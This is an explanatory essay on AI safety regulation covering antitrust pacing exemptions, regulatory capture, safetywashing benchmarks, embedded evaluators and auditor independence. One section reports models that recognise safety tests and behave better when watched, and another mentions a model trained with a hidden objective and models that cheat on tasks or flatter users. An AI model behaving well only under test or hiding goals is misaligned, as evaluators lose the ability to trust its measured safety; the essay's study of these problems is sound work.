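In this second study, customers excluded the lesser-known suppliers. A website can be held responsible for what its suppliers do with visitors' data, so a well-known supplier may seem safer. A bank buying AI could reason the same way and ask a developer with $50 million in revenue for the reports that the law requires only from larger developers. The exemption would then save the small developer very little.

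Neither market is much like frontier AI, where a few companies spend far more on chips than on compliance. The studies are a better guide to the EU's rules for high-risk systems, which will also apply to small makers of recruitment tools.

### The request for an antitrust exemption

American antitrust law bars competitors from agreements that unreasonably restrict trade. A developer may slow its own work, but a court could treat an agreement among several developers to slow down as a pact to limit output. In September 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that the government would need to issue "a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations", according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* instead described AI companies as requesting a "broad" exemption that would permit a coordinated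 slowdown.

Ferguson objected to combining an antitrust exemption with new rules. "Regulation plus antitrust exemption sure sounds like moat-digging," he said, as quoted in Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In business slang, a moat is whatever protects a company from competitors. He was giving his personal opinion and did not name Anthropic.

The combination matters because the leading companies can slow down and stay ahead only if something also holds back their competitors. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* cites an estimate by Mozilla that the best open-weight models were just over four months behind the leading closed American ones. If the leaders paused for six months while everyone else continued at the same pace, the leaders would lose their entire advantage.

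Amodei did ask for more than a voluntary agreement. According to The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?*, he wrote that the most effective method was regulation covering all American frontier companies, including the unwilling, and he wanted tighter controls on chips for China. A cartel would want the same things, but so would somebody sincerely worried about safety, because a slowdown that rivals can ignore achieves much less than a common rule, as Gan's model of racing labs suggests. Ferguson's suspicion is reasonable, but the request is consistent with either motive.

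Max von Thun, Europe director of the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly campaign group, thinks both motives are present. He told Tom's Hardware that many of the companies' views on safety were "very genuinely held", but that the companies "don't have huge moats" and were preparing to raise money from the public. He warned against letting them form a "safety cartel". He still supports regulation, and prefers the EU's AI Act, under which officials and legislators have a say in what counts as safe. Antitrust campaigners can therefore share the suspicion with opponents of regulation but disagree with them about what to do.

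*How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) called the request for an antitrust exemption "a ruse". Officials used milder language but mostly thought the exemption unnecessary. Stanley Woodward, who runs the Justice Department's antitrust division, suggested that existing law could accommodate cooperation on safety and offered a meeting to any lab with a concern. The government had already told companies in a 2014 statement that sharing technical information about cyber threats, if properly designed, was unlikely to break antitrust law. Even Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief lobbyist, said that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google needed no waiver to talk about safety.

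Existing law may well be enough to let developers exchange information about jailbreaks or test one another's models. OpenAI and Anthropic have been negotiating a contract to stress-test each other's commercial models, according to Fladgate's *AI Round-Up* (2026), and nothing in the reported terms limits what either may sell. An agreement on when to release models, or how fast to improve them, is much closer to what antitrust law forbids. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that existing legal protections for joint research would cover such an agreement only in part. Legal 500's *Antitrust & Competition Technology Q3 2026 Update* (2026) reports that by November a lawsuit had already been filed alleging that leading developers had coordinated to slow progress.

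Safety may not be a defence to an antitrust claim. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against the National Society of Professional Engineers, which had forbidden its members to compete on price and argued that cheap engineering would endanger the public. The Court held that antitrust law does not allow the argument that competition itself is harmful. In *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, one expert cited this case as a reason not to let agencies weigh safety benefits against lost competition. Most respondents opposed a formal exemption but thought official guidance would help.

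Another respondent recalled a long history of industries setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. In a well-known example from 1980, the National Fire Protection Association was about to approve plastic pipes for protecting electrical wiring in its model electrical code, which many states and cities adopt as law. Makers of steel pipes recruited 230 people to join the association and vote against the proposal, which failed by 394 votes to 390. In 1988 the Supreme Court refused to give the leading steel company immunity from antitrust law. AI developers would have the same temptation if they voted on a test their rivals must pass, as might happen in the planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

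### Capture and the fight over SB 1047

These suspicions draw on the theory of regulatory capture. In 1971 the economist George Stigler argued that an industry usually acquires its own regulation, which operates mainly for its benefit. The New Indian Express applies his theory to Amodei's essay, and The American Conservative argues that heavy rules would put new companies without large funds out of business.

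The fight over SB 1047 is some evidence against the theory that binding rules protect the largest developers. According to Lessig, the bill covered very few companies and required them to adopt safety protocols of a kind they would say they already had. Yet OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed it, and Governor Newsom vetoed it. Anthropic was the exception among the large developers and concluded that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs.

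But SB 1047 also required outside audits, protection for whistleblowers and reasonable care to prevent disasters. These duties could cost a large developer far more than the paperwork, since it has more models in use and more money to lose in court. A company can consistently oppose rules that mainly burden itself while supporting rules that mainly burden its rivals. SB 1047 is therefore good evidence against the claim that large developers welcome any regulation, but weak evidence against the narrower claim that they favour the rules that suit them.

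Amodei's later proposals are hard to classify on this basis. In the essay thezvi discusses, Amodei proposes a federal law that sets minimum requirements and lets states go further in most areas. That would expose Anthropic to stricter rules, which a company seeking protection would normally try to avoid. But developers might also have to complete several sets of state paperwork instead of one, which would be easier for Anthropic than for a new company.

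### Open-weight developers

A developer that publishes its model's parameters can't meet some safety duties, such as monitoring how strangers use their copies or withdrawing a faulty model. During the debate on SB 1047, members of Congress argued that open models let small companies and universities build on work they couldn't afford to do themselves. They said the bill would discourage open releases by making the original developer liable for other people's misuse.

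Lessig replied that the bill didn't make developers liable merely because somebody misused a model, and that its shutdown requirement applied only to models under the developer's control. He probably read the bill correctly, but a developer that can't monitor or recall its model has fewer ways to show that it took reasonable care. The bill could therefore still have made open publication riskier than selling access.

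The developers' own objections in 2026 were more about who writes the rules. Aidan Gomez, co-founder of the Canadian company Cohere, which has published the parameters of several models, wrote that "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver" should not write the rules for AI. Mark Zuckerberg, whose company Meta has published many open-weight models, argued that labs already had strong incentives to move at a safe pace. Both men's companies would compete with those that asked for pacing, so they too have the conflict of interest that von Thun describes.

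Rules that treat open models differently are not necessarily protectionist. Catherine Flick, an ethics professor at the University of Staffordshire, told Tom's Hardware that misuse is hard to prevent once people share open models with the refusals removed. She did not accept that the benefits to security research outweighed this risk.

### What less competition would do to release dates

Compliance costs might leave fewer new developers in the market, delay releases by leading developers, or let developers protected from competition release models sooner. The data-protection studies provide evidence only on the first possibility, because they measured which apps and suppliers survived. Google's share grew after the GDPR, but this does not show that it launched anything earlier.

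The clearest evidence that standards slow leading developers comes from the developers themselves, chiefly OpenAI's admission that its safety requirements delay releases. An agreement among developers to slow down would have a stronger effect if they kept to it, which worries antitrust lawyers because customers would wait longer and might pay more.

The third possibility is the one in which entrenchment would speed up deployment, but it has the least support. The rule would have to keep rivals out, and a company with fewer rivals would have to release its models sooner. In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow gave a reason to expect the opposite. A company that already dominates a market gains less from a new product, because the new product partly replaces its own sales. If a protected developer earns $10 billion a year from its current model and would earn $13 billion a year from the next one,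 a month's delay costs it $250 million. A newcomer that expected the same $13 billion but had no existing sales would lose more than $1 billion by waiting a month, so it has much more reason to hurry.

Protection from competition could still speed up some releases. A developer confident of its market may invest more in training, and one with an experienced compliance team can get through each review faster. But in the models of AI races by Gan and by Jensen and colleagues, developers take risks because of pressure from rivals, so removing the rivals should give them more time. Protecting the leading companies would be more likely to raise prices and concentrate control of AI than to speed up releases. Someone mainly worried about speed might even accept that trade-off, but Ferguson and von Thun would both reject it.

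## When compliance does not make systems safer

A developer can meet a safety standard and leave its product as dangerous as before, which makes the costs and delays described so far harder to justify. The test may measure something other than safety, the developer may choose or pay its own examiner, or a court or regulator may accept a procedure without asking whether it works.

### Safety benchmarks that track capability

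A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that produces a score. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) asked whether popular safety benchmarks measured anything beyond a model's general ability. Safetywashing means presenting work as a safety gain when it adds little or no safety.

The researchers collected the results of 26 chat models on 12 capability benchmarks, covering subjects such as mathematics, medicine and common sense. They used a statistical method, principal component analysis, to combine each model's results into one capability score, which accounted for about 71 per cent of the variation between models. They then ranked the models by capability and by each safety benchmark, and calculated how closely the two rankings agreed. The result is 1 if the rankings are identical, about 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if one reverses the other. With five models,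 swapping just the top two would give 0.9.

| Safety benchmark | What it is meant to measure | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Understanding long texts, used in research on supervising AI | 0.89 |
| ETHICS | Recognising everyday moral considerations | 0.82 |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 0.81 |
| MT-Bench | Giving answers that people prefer | 0.79 |
| Discrim-Eval | Treating groups equally in decisions such as loans | 0.33 |
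| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful behaviour in text games | −0.50 |
| Sycophancy | Not simply repeating the user's opinion | −0.67 |

As a rough comparison, the capability benchmarks had an average correlation of 0.68 with one another. A developer could therefore expect a better score on ETHICS or TruthfulQA just by training a larger model, and could advertise the improvement as progress on safety. The negative correlations are more worrying, because they mean the more capable models flattered users more.

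The choice of formula can matter as much as the choice of questions. A model is well calibrated if its stated confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose one model answers 60 per cent of questions correctly and always gives its confidence as 60 per cent, while another answers 90 per cent correctly and always gives its confidence as 100 per cent. The first is perfectly calibrated and the second is overconfident. But the second gets a better Brier score, a common measure that averages the squared gap between confidence and outcome, because it answers more questions correctly. It scores 0.10 and the first scores 0.24, where lower is better. Ren and colleagues found that Brier scores correlated at 0.96 with accuracy across language models, whereas a measure of calibration error alone correlated at only 0.20.

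A safety benchmark can be useful to customers even if its scores correlate highly with general capability. If a more capable model repeats fewer medical myths, its users are safer, whatever the reason. But the score doesn't show that the developer's safety work caused the improvement, and it doesn't measure dangers that grow with capability, such as skill at hacking.

The figures are also dated. The study included models as small as Qwen-1.5 0.5B, which has half a billion parameters, and others more than a hundred times larger. Over that range, capability will largely determine most scores. Safety work might explain more of the difference among the frontier models of 2026, which are much closer to one another in capability. Ren and colleagues recommended that every new safety benchmark report its correlation with capability, which would settle the question for current models with little extra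 work.

### Tests that a model recognises

A safety test can also measure whether the model detects that it is being tested. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. The model pointed out that it was being tested or refused to answer in about 13 per cent of cases, much more often than earlier models, according to Transformer's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 knows when it’s being tested*. Anthropic reported that the model generally behaved "unusually well" after detecting a test.

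A model that recognises when it is being tested can score as safer than it is. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10 per cent of real situations that tempt it, but in only 1 per cent of tests it recognises. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, evaluators will measure a misbehaviour rate of 2.8 per cent. If the next version recognises 95 per cent but otherwise behaves the same, they will measure about 1.5 per cent. The measured rate will have nearly halved without making customers any safer.

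Anthropic's researchers tried to measure this effect by suppressing patterns inside the model that seemed to represent the idea of a fake or suspicious situation. The model then mentioned tests less, and in some cases it misbehaved more. But it was still at least as well behaved as earlier Claude models, so recognising tests explained only part of its improvement. This is a better check than rerunning the test, but it depends on finding the right patterns and requires access to the model's internals.

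### The dispute over embedded evaluators

Outside testers should be less tempted than the developer to choose a flattering measure. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) listed protection against blind spots among the reasons for using them, and said the company hoped to foster trust in its evaluations. Testers can add to that trust even when they have too little time to protect against blind spots.

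SecureBio, a nonprofit that tests models' biological capabilities, agreed to examine GPT-6 Astra in five working days before its release, but got four and had to narrow its assessment. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that AEF-1, a voluntary standard for such tests, says at least 20 working days are often necessary. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, another testing group, said evaluators often got only 10 to 14 days' notice. A four-day test hardly delays a launch, but it still appears in the launch documents.

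In September 2026, Amodei promised that evaluators would work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, report incidents and check whether the company followed its own safety practices. He admitted that although Anthropic's existing safety reports run to hundreds of pages, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit" (quoted in Ball, 2026, *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*). Sam Altman said that OpenAI would match the commitment.

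AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* reports that Anthropic's first choice for the work was Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, and that Anthropic would fund it directly. Anthropic said the money should eventually come from pooled or government sources. On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers published a letter saying that evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they examine. Accenture and Anthropic had run a joint business group since December 2025, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*.

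The next dispute was over who would control what the evaluators published. Amodei had written that they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI had endorsed "editorial independence". But Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews* cited two people familiar with the talks as saying that both companies were still seeking strict control over publication on 5 October. Anthropic replied that this did not describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish. OpenAI said it wanted only to remove confidential information, not to approve whole reports.

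Companies have secrets worth protecting. An evaluator who has studied one developer's training methods could take them to a rival, and a full account of a jailbreak could help criminals. Evaluators need confidentiality too. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, note that a test loses its value if the developer sees the questions in advance. But the details a company most wants to keep private, such as how it trained a model, may also be the evidence that the model is dangerous.

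By late November, Anthropic and OpenAI had agreed on different terms with different evaluators. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes Anthropic's terms, and thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* describes OpenAI's.

| Evaluator | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Similar to an internal risk team's, but no customer data, legal advice or model architecture | No veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, and METR can object to them publicly |
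| SecureBio at Anthropic | One chapter of a risk report | Needs Anthropic's approval |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, for four months | Two reports. OpenAI must formally confirm information from staff unless Apollo can establish it independently |
| Transluce at OpenAI | Selected models and alignment tests, for six weeks | Nothing about models used only inside OpenAI |

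METR's terms at Anthropic are by far the strongest. Even under those terms, readers will learn that something was redacted but not whether it mattered. An opinion piece in Financial Express suggests asking an independent security expert to rule on disputed redactions, which would deal with that problem without publishing the redacted material.

OpenAI's evaluators have narrower tasks. thezvi welcomed the four groups OpenAI had chosen but argued that the agreements fell well short of Altman's pledge, partly because none of the projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its safety commitments. Three safety researchers OpenAI had recently dismissed said the arrangements would make it easy to hide things. They may have a grievance, but anyone can check their complaint against the published terms.

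An evaluator may also hold back without being told to. After the July break-in at Hugging Face, METR and Redwood Research planned to spend two days at OpenAI but spent six, over three visits. They received a more complete set of transcripts only on the last visit, after pointing out gaps. They edited their report's emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments, but stood by its conclusions. According to Reuters, they acknowledged that their worry about deterring other developers from inviting outsiders in after a serious incident had influenced what they chose to write and redact.

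Evaluators can still have a conflict of interest when AI companies don't pay them. METR takes no money from AI companies, but NPR reports that it told readers its access to unreleased models and free computing gave it a reason to stay on cordial terms with developers. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* lists Anthropic's requirements for evaluators, which include having no financial or operational dependence on the company. Faculty does not meet the financial requirement, and METR's need for access makes it hard to say that it fully meets the operational one.

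Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners governments place inside large banks. But a bank examiner works for the regulator and keeps the job even if the bank is displeased.

### An experiment with factory auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on companies hiring their own auditors comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, which required many polluting factories to pay a private firm each year to measure their emissions and report to the regulator. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different arrangement over two years, and published the results in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors*.

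They divided 473 plants at random into two groups. One kept the existing system. For the other, they made four changes:

- the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random;
- a central fund paid each auditor a fixed fee, high enough to cover a proper audit;
- other engineers repeated a random sample of the measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were accurate.

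Under the old system, auditors reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, meaning dust and soot, but independent measurements showed that 59 per cent did. Many of the auditors' readings fell suspiciously just below the limit. Auditors under the new arrangement were about 80 per cent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied.

The plants' emissions also fell by 0.21 standard deviations compared with the other group, and the heaviest polluters made most of the reduction. If emissions follow a bell curve, a fall of that size would move a typical plant from the middle of the range to about the 42nd percentile. This modest improvement came without a change in the pollution limits, but it depended on a regulator that could already order a plant to close and now had truthful reports to act on.

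Because the researchers changed several things together, the experiment can't separate the effect of random assignment from the effects of pay and repeated measurements. But it does show that people in the same profession, using the same instruments, can produce very different reports when somebody else hires them.

AI developers still choose their evaluators and agree the scope of the work with them. METR's independent funding resembles one of Gujarat's changes, but no outside body assigns evaluators to companies. Even with independent funding, AI evaluations would be harder to check. A second engineer can measure the same chimney, but two competent AI evaluators may design different tests and both report correct findings. Repeating an AI test would expose a dishonest report, but it would not show that the test measures the wrong thing.

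### When courts accept the procedure

Even an honest audit may examine only whether a company has the right policies. Lauren Edelman, a sociologist of law, studied how American courts came to treat such policies as evidence of compliance. The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but left much unclear about what employers had to do. Employers responded with written policies, complaints procedures and equal-opportunity offices.

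In Edelman's account, judges first mentioned these structures in their opinions, then treated them as relevant to whether an employer had discriminated. Eventually some judges inferred fair treatment from the existence of a procedure, without examining whether the procedure worked. The companies had in effect helped to define the law meant to govern them. Edelman and four colleagues examined 1,024 federal court opinions from 1965 to 1999 and found that this kind of deference had become more common.

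The study examined what judges wrote, not conditions at work. Some complaints procedures presumably did help employees, and most disputes never reached a written opinion. But the study shows how a symbol of compliance can gain legal value without proof that it achieves anything.

AI safety law could develop in the same way. California's SB 813 treats an audit as relevant evidence in a lawsuit, which puts Edelman's second stage into the statute. Whether judges go on to the third will depend on whether they ask what the auditor tested. Anthropic wrote a compliance framework for California's SB 53 that is separate from its Responsible Scaling Policy, and thezvi sees this as an early warning. He calls the first a submission for the law and the second the one "for real". A company may sensibly promise less where a breach brings penalties, so having two documents doesn't prove that the legal one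 is empty. But a regulator who read only the legal document might not learn how the company actually makes decisions.

### Responsible Care in the chemical industry

When an industry runs its own programme, it may make little difference whether members follow the procedures. A gas leak at a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984. By the end of the decade, the American chemical industry's trade association had introduced Responsible Care, which required members to adopt codes on pollution, plant safety and communication with neighbours. In its early years, the programme had no compulsory outside audits and no real penalty for ignoring the codes.

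In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), Andrew King and Michael Lenox compared members of Responsible Care, a chemical industry programme, with non-members. They used federal data on toxic emissions between 1987 and 1996, adjusted for each plant's size and line of business. They found no evidence that the programme made members improve faster. If anything, members improved more slowly than other companies. Firms that polluted heavily for their sector were also more likely to belong, perhaps because they had the most to gain from a better reputation.

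That last finding complicates the comparison, because a dirty firm may have old plants that are hard to clean up. But Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger designed a 2013 study to deal with this problem and concluded, more harshly, that membership raised a plant's toxic pollution by about 16 per cent compared with similar plants outside the programme.

In a companion study, the same two researchers found that Responsible Care had reduced accidents at members' plants by roughly two-thirds. One likely explanation is that an explosion can kill a company's own workers and stop production, while neighbours bear most of the harm from routine emissions. A voluntary programme may help companies do what already serves their interests. If AI developers behave similarly, industry standards should be better at preventing leaks of customer data than catastrophes that mostly harm people with no connection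 to the company.

### What *Anti-Regulatory AI* documents

Yew and Judge argue that safety practices not only satisfy existing rules but also steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. Part of this is well documented. In 2023, OpenAI told the American government that the science of evaluating AI risks was "nascent" and urged it to help that science mature. In its 2024 letter on California's SB 1047, Anthropic also called evaluations "nascent" and gave this as a reason not to legislate "too prescriptively, too early". Yet the companies' frameworks describe evaluations as "strong evidence" or "science-backed".

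The paper describes a feedback loop in which tests are treated as reliable enough to justify self-regulation but too immature for law. People can hold this position in good faith, since a company can revise a bad test in a month, while a legislature may take years to revise one written into law. But a test too weak to justify blocking a model is also weak grounds for telling the public that the model is safe.

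Yew and Judge also quote Anthropic as saying, when it introduced its scaling policy in 2023, that the policy would not alter current uses of Claude or "disrupt availability of our products". So at its launch the policy could give the company some legitimacy without delaying a sale, though it later led to expensive safeguards.

The paper has less evidence about the effect on regulators. In its clearest case, Google asked the EU in 2021 to leave open-source software outside the AI Act, and the final law partly did so. This doesn't show that the request caused the concession, since many others wanted the same thing, and the Act still places extra duties on open models with systemic risk. The paper includes no interviews with officials and no comparison with places where companies had no evaluations to point to. Yew and Judge explicitly do not claim that the safety techniques fail. They show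 that companies use these techniques as arguments, but not how often the arguments work. Whether voluntary standards displace stricter laws is a separate question that needs evidence from legislatures.

### What makes an audit useful

The evidence is strongest for having someone other than the company choose and pay its auditors, and for having a second party repeat part of the auditors' work. In AI, a public body or pooled fund could assign evaluators at random from an approved list, and a second team could rerun a random fifth of the tests. Robin Bloomfield, who founded a British safety consultancy, told NPR that people with the necessary expertise will probably have crossed paths with the companies. Random assignment is useful in a field this small because an evaluator who displeases one developer would not lose the next contract.

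An audit's success also seems to depend on how much access the auditors have. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Anthropic researchers and their collaborators trained a model to have a hidden aim, then asked four teams to find it. The three teams with access to the model's parameters and training data found it, but the fourth, which could only send the model questions as a customer would, did not. Four teams is a tiny sample, and Anthropic ran the exercise, but planting a known fault is a good way to test what an audit can detect.

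Companies must also be required to fix the problems testers find, or evaluation may end up as a "checkbox exercise", according to Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital-rights group, quoted in *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026). Gujarat and Responsible Care are consistent with her view, but they differ from each other in too many other ways to prove it.

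Evaluators rightly reply that imperfect tests still find real faults. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research said there was now fairly strong evidence that current AI systems that cheat on their tasks are not doing so for very long-term goals. Conrad Stosz of Transluce said evaluation results were among the industry's best evidence about safety. A four-day test is worth having if it finds a dangerous flaw, and it would be foolish to stop testing until the science is perfect.

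A weak test is much better at finding a fault than at showing there isn't one. Suppose that 20 of 100 models have a dangerous flaw, and a test catches 30 per cent of the flawed ones without raising any false alarms. It finds six, which their developers can repair. Of the 94 models that pass, 14 are still dangerous, so passing lowers the chance that a model is flawed only from 20 per cent to about 15 per cent. Developers should be free to announce that a model has passed, but they ought to disclose that the test catches only 30 per cent of flawed models.

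## Whether weak rules prevent or prepare stronger ones

Legislators might learn that their safety test catches only 30 per cent of dangerous models. Critics of modest reforms expect that legislators would then decide they had already dealt with AI. Supporters expect them to pay for a better test, or think a weak test is better than nothing in the meantime. By December 2026 there was a short record to check these predictions against: several state laws, some failed bills, a voluntary agreement at the White House and repeated federal attempts to override the states.

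### Four half measures

Hartzog and colleagues sort popular AI policies into four groups. They think each can leave people feeling protected when they are not.

| Half measure | What it offers | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | Disclosures, audits and notices | People may see a problem but have no power to change it |
| Technical improvement | Less biased or more private systems | A system that works better can still serve a harmful purpose |
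| Self-imposed standards | Ethics codes and advisory boards | Companies promise to avoid things they never planned to do, and nobody can enforce the promise |
| Individual control | Consent, and ownership of data | Users choose only among the options the company designed |

Technical improvement is the least obvious of the four. If a facial recognition system makes fewer mistakes with dark-skinned faces, it treats people more fairly, but it also becomes more useful to anyone who wants to track them. Hartzog and colleagues allow that the limits in Maryland's 2024 law on police use of the technology may be meaningful, but say that the law also legitimised the practice. A frontier safety law can legitimise a model in the same way, because it may cover how a developer manages the risk of catastrophe but not whether it should build the model. Campaigners for a pause can use this argument about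 guardrails, but Hartzog and colleagues are not mainly worried about catastrophe, and they call the debate about human extinction a red herring that distracts from present harms.

They object to only some half measures. They consider self-imposed standards ineffective, but describe transparency and technical improvement as foundations to build on. They also cite a modest step that led to a stronger proposal. A Connecticut working group on AI helped produce a broad bill, including a duty of care, which passed the state senate in 2024 but failed under the threat of a veto. They regard this as an exception, and think political momentum ends in most such committees.

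The evidence that weak rules prevent stronger ones comes mainly from privacy law, where proponents of this view say 25 years of procedural protections have failed spectacularly. American privacy law did stay weak for a long time, but lobbying and a divided Congress could have kept it weak even without those protections. Europe also started with weaker data protection rules, in 1995, and later replaced them with the GDPR.

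### Reforms that stabilise an institution

Prison reformers have long argued about which improvements make a harsh system easier to dismantle and which make it easier to defend. In the 1960s the French writer André Gorz distinguished reforms that fit within an existing system from those that shift power away from it. Ben Green, who studies technology and public policy, used similar reasoning in *The False Promise of Risk Assessments* (2020). American courts were adopting algorithms that estimate whether a defendant released before trial will miss a court date or commit a crime. Supporters hoped the scores would make judges less biased and reduce the number of people in jail.

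Green doubted both, because judges can ignore a score and somebody still has to decide how much risk justifies jail. His deeper objection was that accurate predictions don't challenge the practice of jailing people for what they might do, and make it harder to oppose by making it look scientific.

Megan Stevenson, a law professor, found some support for the first doubt in Kentucky, where a 2011 law made judges consider risk scores. Releases before trial rose only slightly, and the effect faded as judges returned to their old habits. New Jersey also adopted a risk algorithm, but in 2017 it nearly abolished cash bail as well. Its pretrial jail population fell by more than 40 per cent between the end of 2015 and the end of 2018, although part of the fall came before the law took effect. Changing what courts could do seems to have mattered more than giving them better predictions, but comparing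 two states can't prove it.

Applying Green's approach to AI means asking who gains a new power. A law that lets developers write and publish their own safety frameworks leaves the important decisions with them. A law that protects whistleblowers takes away a developer's power to punish employees who report dangers. California's SB 53 does both. How a reform is judged also depends on what the reformer wants. A licensing system would stabilise the industry, which is a defect for someone who wants frontier development to end but may be the whole aim for someone who wants it to continue safely.

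### Self-regulation that forestalls a law

In *Self-Regulation and Social Welfare* (2000), the economists John Maxwell, Thomas Lyon and Steven Hackett described how companies might use modest reforms to avoid a stricter law. Campaigning for a law is expensive, so if companies improve their behaviour enough, the remaining benefit of a law no longer justifies the cost of the campaign, and the public doesn't campaign for one.

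Suppose a law would bring the public $100 million in benefits and a campaign for it would cost $30 million. Voluntary measures that people think are worth just over $70 million will then prevent the campaign, because the law would seem to add less than the campaign costs.

| Situation | Cost of a campaign | Real value of the voluntary measures | What the public would gain from a campaign, after costs |
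|---|---|---|---|
| People judge the measures correctly | $30 million | $70 million | $70 million |
| Campaigning becomes harder | $60 million | $40 million | $40 million |
| People think the measures are worth twice their real value | $30 million | $35 million | $70 million |

In the first two rows, the public loses nothing by accepting the voluntary measures, and the companies avoid a stricter law. Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett reached the same conclusion under certain conditions. Forestalling a law can still harm the public when people overestimate what they are getting, as in the third row. Safetywashing would lead people to make this mistake. Companies might also invest in making laws harder to pass because, as the second row shows, they can then offer less.

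The three economists also tested the model on releases of toxic chemicals in American states between 1988 and 1992. Releases fell faster in states where more people belonged to environmental groups. The economists took high membership as a sign that companies faced a greater threat of regulation. The pattern fits the model, but companies in those states may also have had customers who cared more about the environment, or stricter local officials.

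Under the model, voluntary restraint weakens when the threat of a law recedes. The AI Now Institute describes a similar change across the AI industry, which it attributes to the shift of power in Washington towards deregulation. Sam Altman told Congress in 2023 that regulation was "essential", and 15 months later OpenAI was lobbying against California's SB 1047. Altman could reply that he supported regulation but wanted a different law.

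### The case for accepting a weak rule

Someone who wants governments to ban superintelligent AI until developers can prove it safe may still have good reasons to support a much milder law. To enforce a ban, officials would need to know which companies can train advanced models, and reporting rules would help them find out. Whistleblower protection and compulsory publication of test results make the public more likely to hear about alarming behaviour before a disaster. Politicians may also find a strict rule less radical once they have passed a mild one. But they may instead feel that they have done enough, and campaigners could have spent the time on the strict rule. Campaigners lose little of that time if they only endorse the mild bill and no stricter bill is competing with it.

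Psychologists call the hoped-for effect the foot in the door. In an experiment reported in 1966, Jonathan Freedman and Scott Fraser asked Californians to put a large, ugly road-safety sign in their front gardens. When this was the first request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 76 per cent of those who had earlier accepted a tiny sign on the same subject. But when Arthur Beaman and colleagues combined the available studies in 1983, they found only a small average effect, and nearly half of the studies showed no effect or the opposite one.

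Starting with a large request can work too. In 1975 Robert Cialdini and colleagues asked students to accompany young offenders on a trip to the zoo. Of the students who heard only this request, 17 per cent agreed, compared with 50 per cent of those who had just refused to counsel young offenders for two hours a week over two years. A campaigner who generalised from this experiment would begin with the strict bill. Neither experiment is strong evidence about legislatures, where votes depend more on parties, donors and elections than on anyone's wish to appear consistent or reasonable.

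Salib (2025) made a more practical argument in *For AI Safety Regulation, a Bird in the Hand Is Worth Many*, written while New York's RAISE Act awaited the governor's signature. Salib, a law professor, is sceptical of most AI regulation but supports narrow laws against disasters. He argued that the first state law could not create a confusing patchwork, because there was nothing for it to conflict with. Other states could copy it, and if conflicting laws did appear, Congress could override them then. He saw little prospect of a federal safety law under an administration that opposed the idea, so he thought rejecting the state laws on offer would mean having none.

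Eighteen months later other states had indeed passed similar laws, and Congress still had not acted. But Salib's argument also assumes that accepting a weak law won't greatly reduce the chance of a strong one. Suppose a weak law would remove 5 per cent of the risk of an AI disaster and a strong law would remove 50 per cent. Suppose also that if legislators pass nothing now, they have a 30 per cent chance of passing the strong law later.

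| Choice now | Later chance of the strong law | Average reduction in risk |
|---|---|---|
| Pass nothing | 30% | 15% |
| Pass the weak law, and interest falls | 20% | 14% |
| Pass the weak law, and interest stays the same | 30% | 18.5% |
| Pass the weak law, and interest grows | 40% | 23% |

The weak law is worth passing unless it reduces the chance of the strong one to below about 22 per cent. If the weak law removed only 1 per cent of the risk, the cut-off would be nearly 29 per cent, and even a slight loss of interest in the strong law would mean the weak one was not worth passing. Hartzog and Salib could both be right about different laws, because the less a rule achieves by itself, the more its value depends on what legislators do next.

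### What happened to the state laws

California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, turned a voluntary practice into a legal duty. Large developers must publish and follow a safety framework and report critical safety incidents to the state, and they may not punish whistleblowers. A company can still rewrite its framework, but it must publish and justify the change. Paul Christiano had expected company policies to make regulation easier, and here they at least gave legislators an existing practice to write into law.

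California arrived at SB 53 by retreating from the stricter SB 1047, which would have required outside audits and imposed a duty of reasonable care. After vetoing SB 1047 in 2024, Governor Newsom asked a group of experts for advice, and their report outlined the approach that SB 53 adopted. The Carnegie Endowment's *Trust but Verify* takes its title from this approach, in which companies design their own risk management and officials get some means of checking it. In this case, the weaker law looks more like a substitute for stronger rules than a step toward them.

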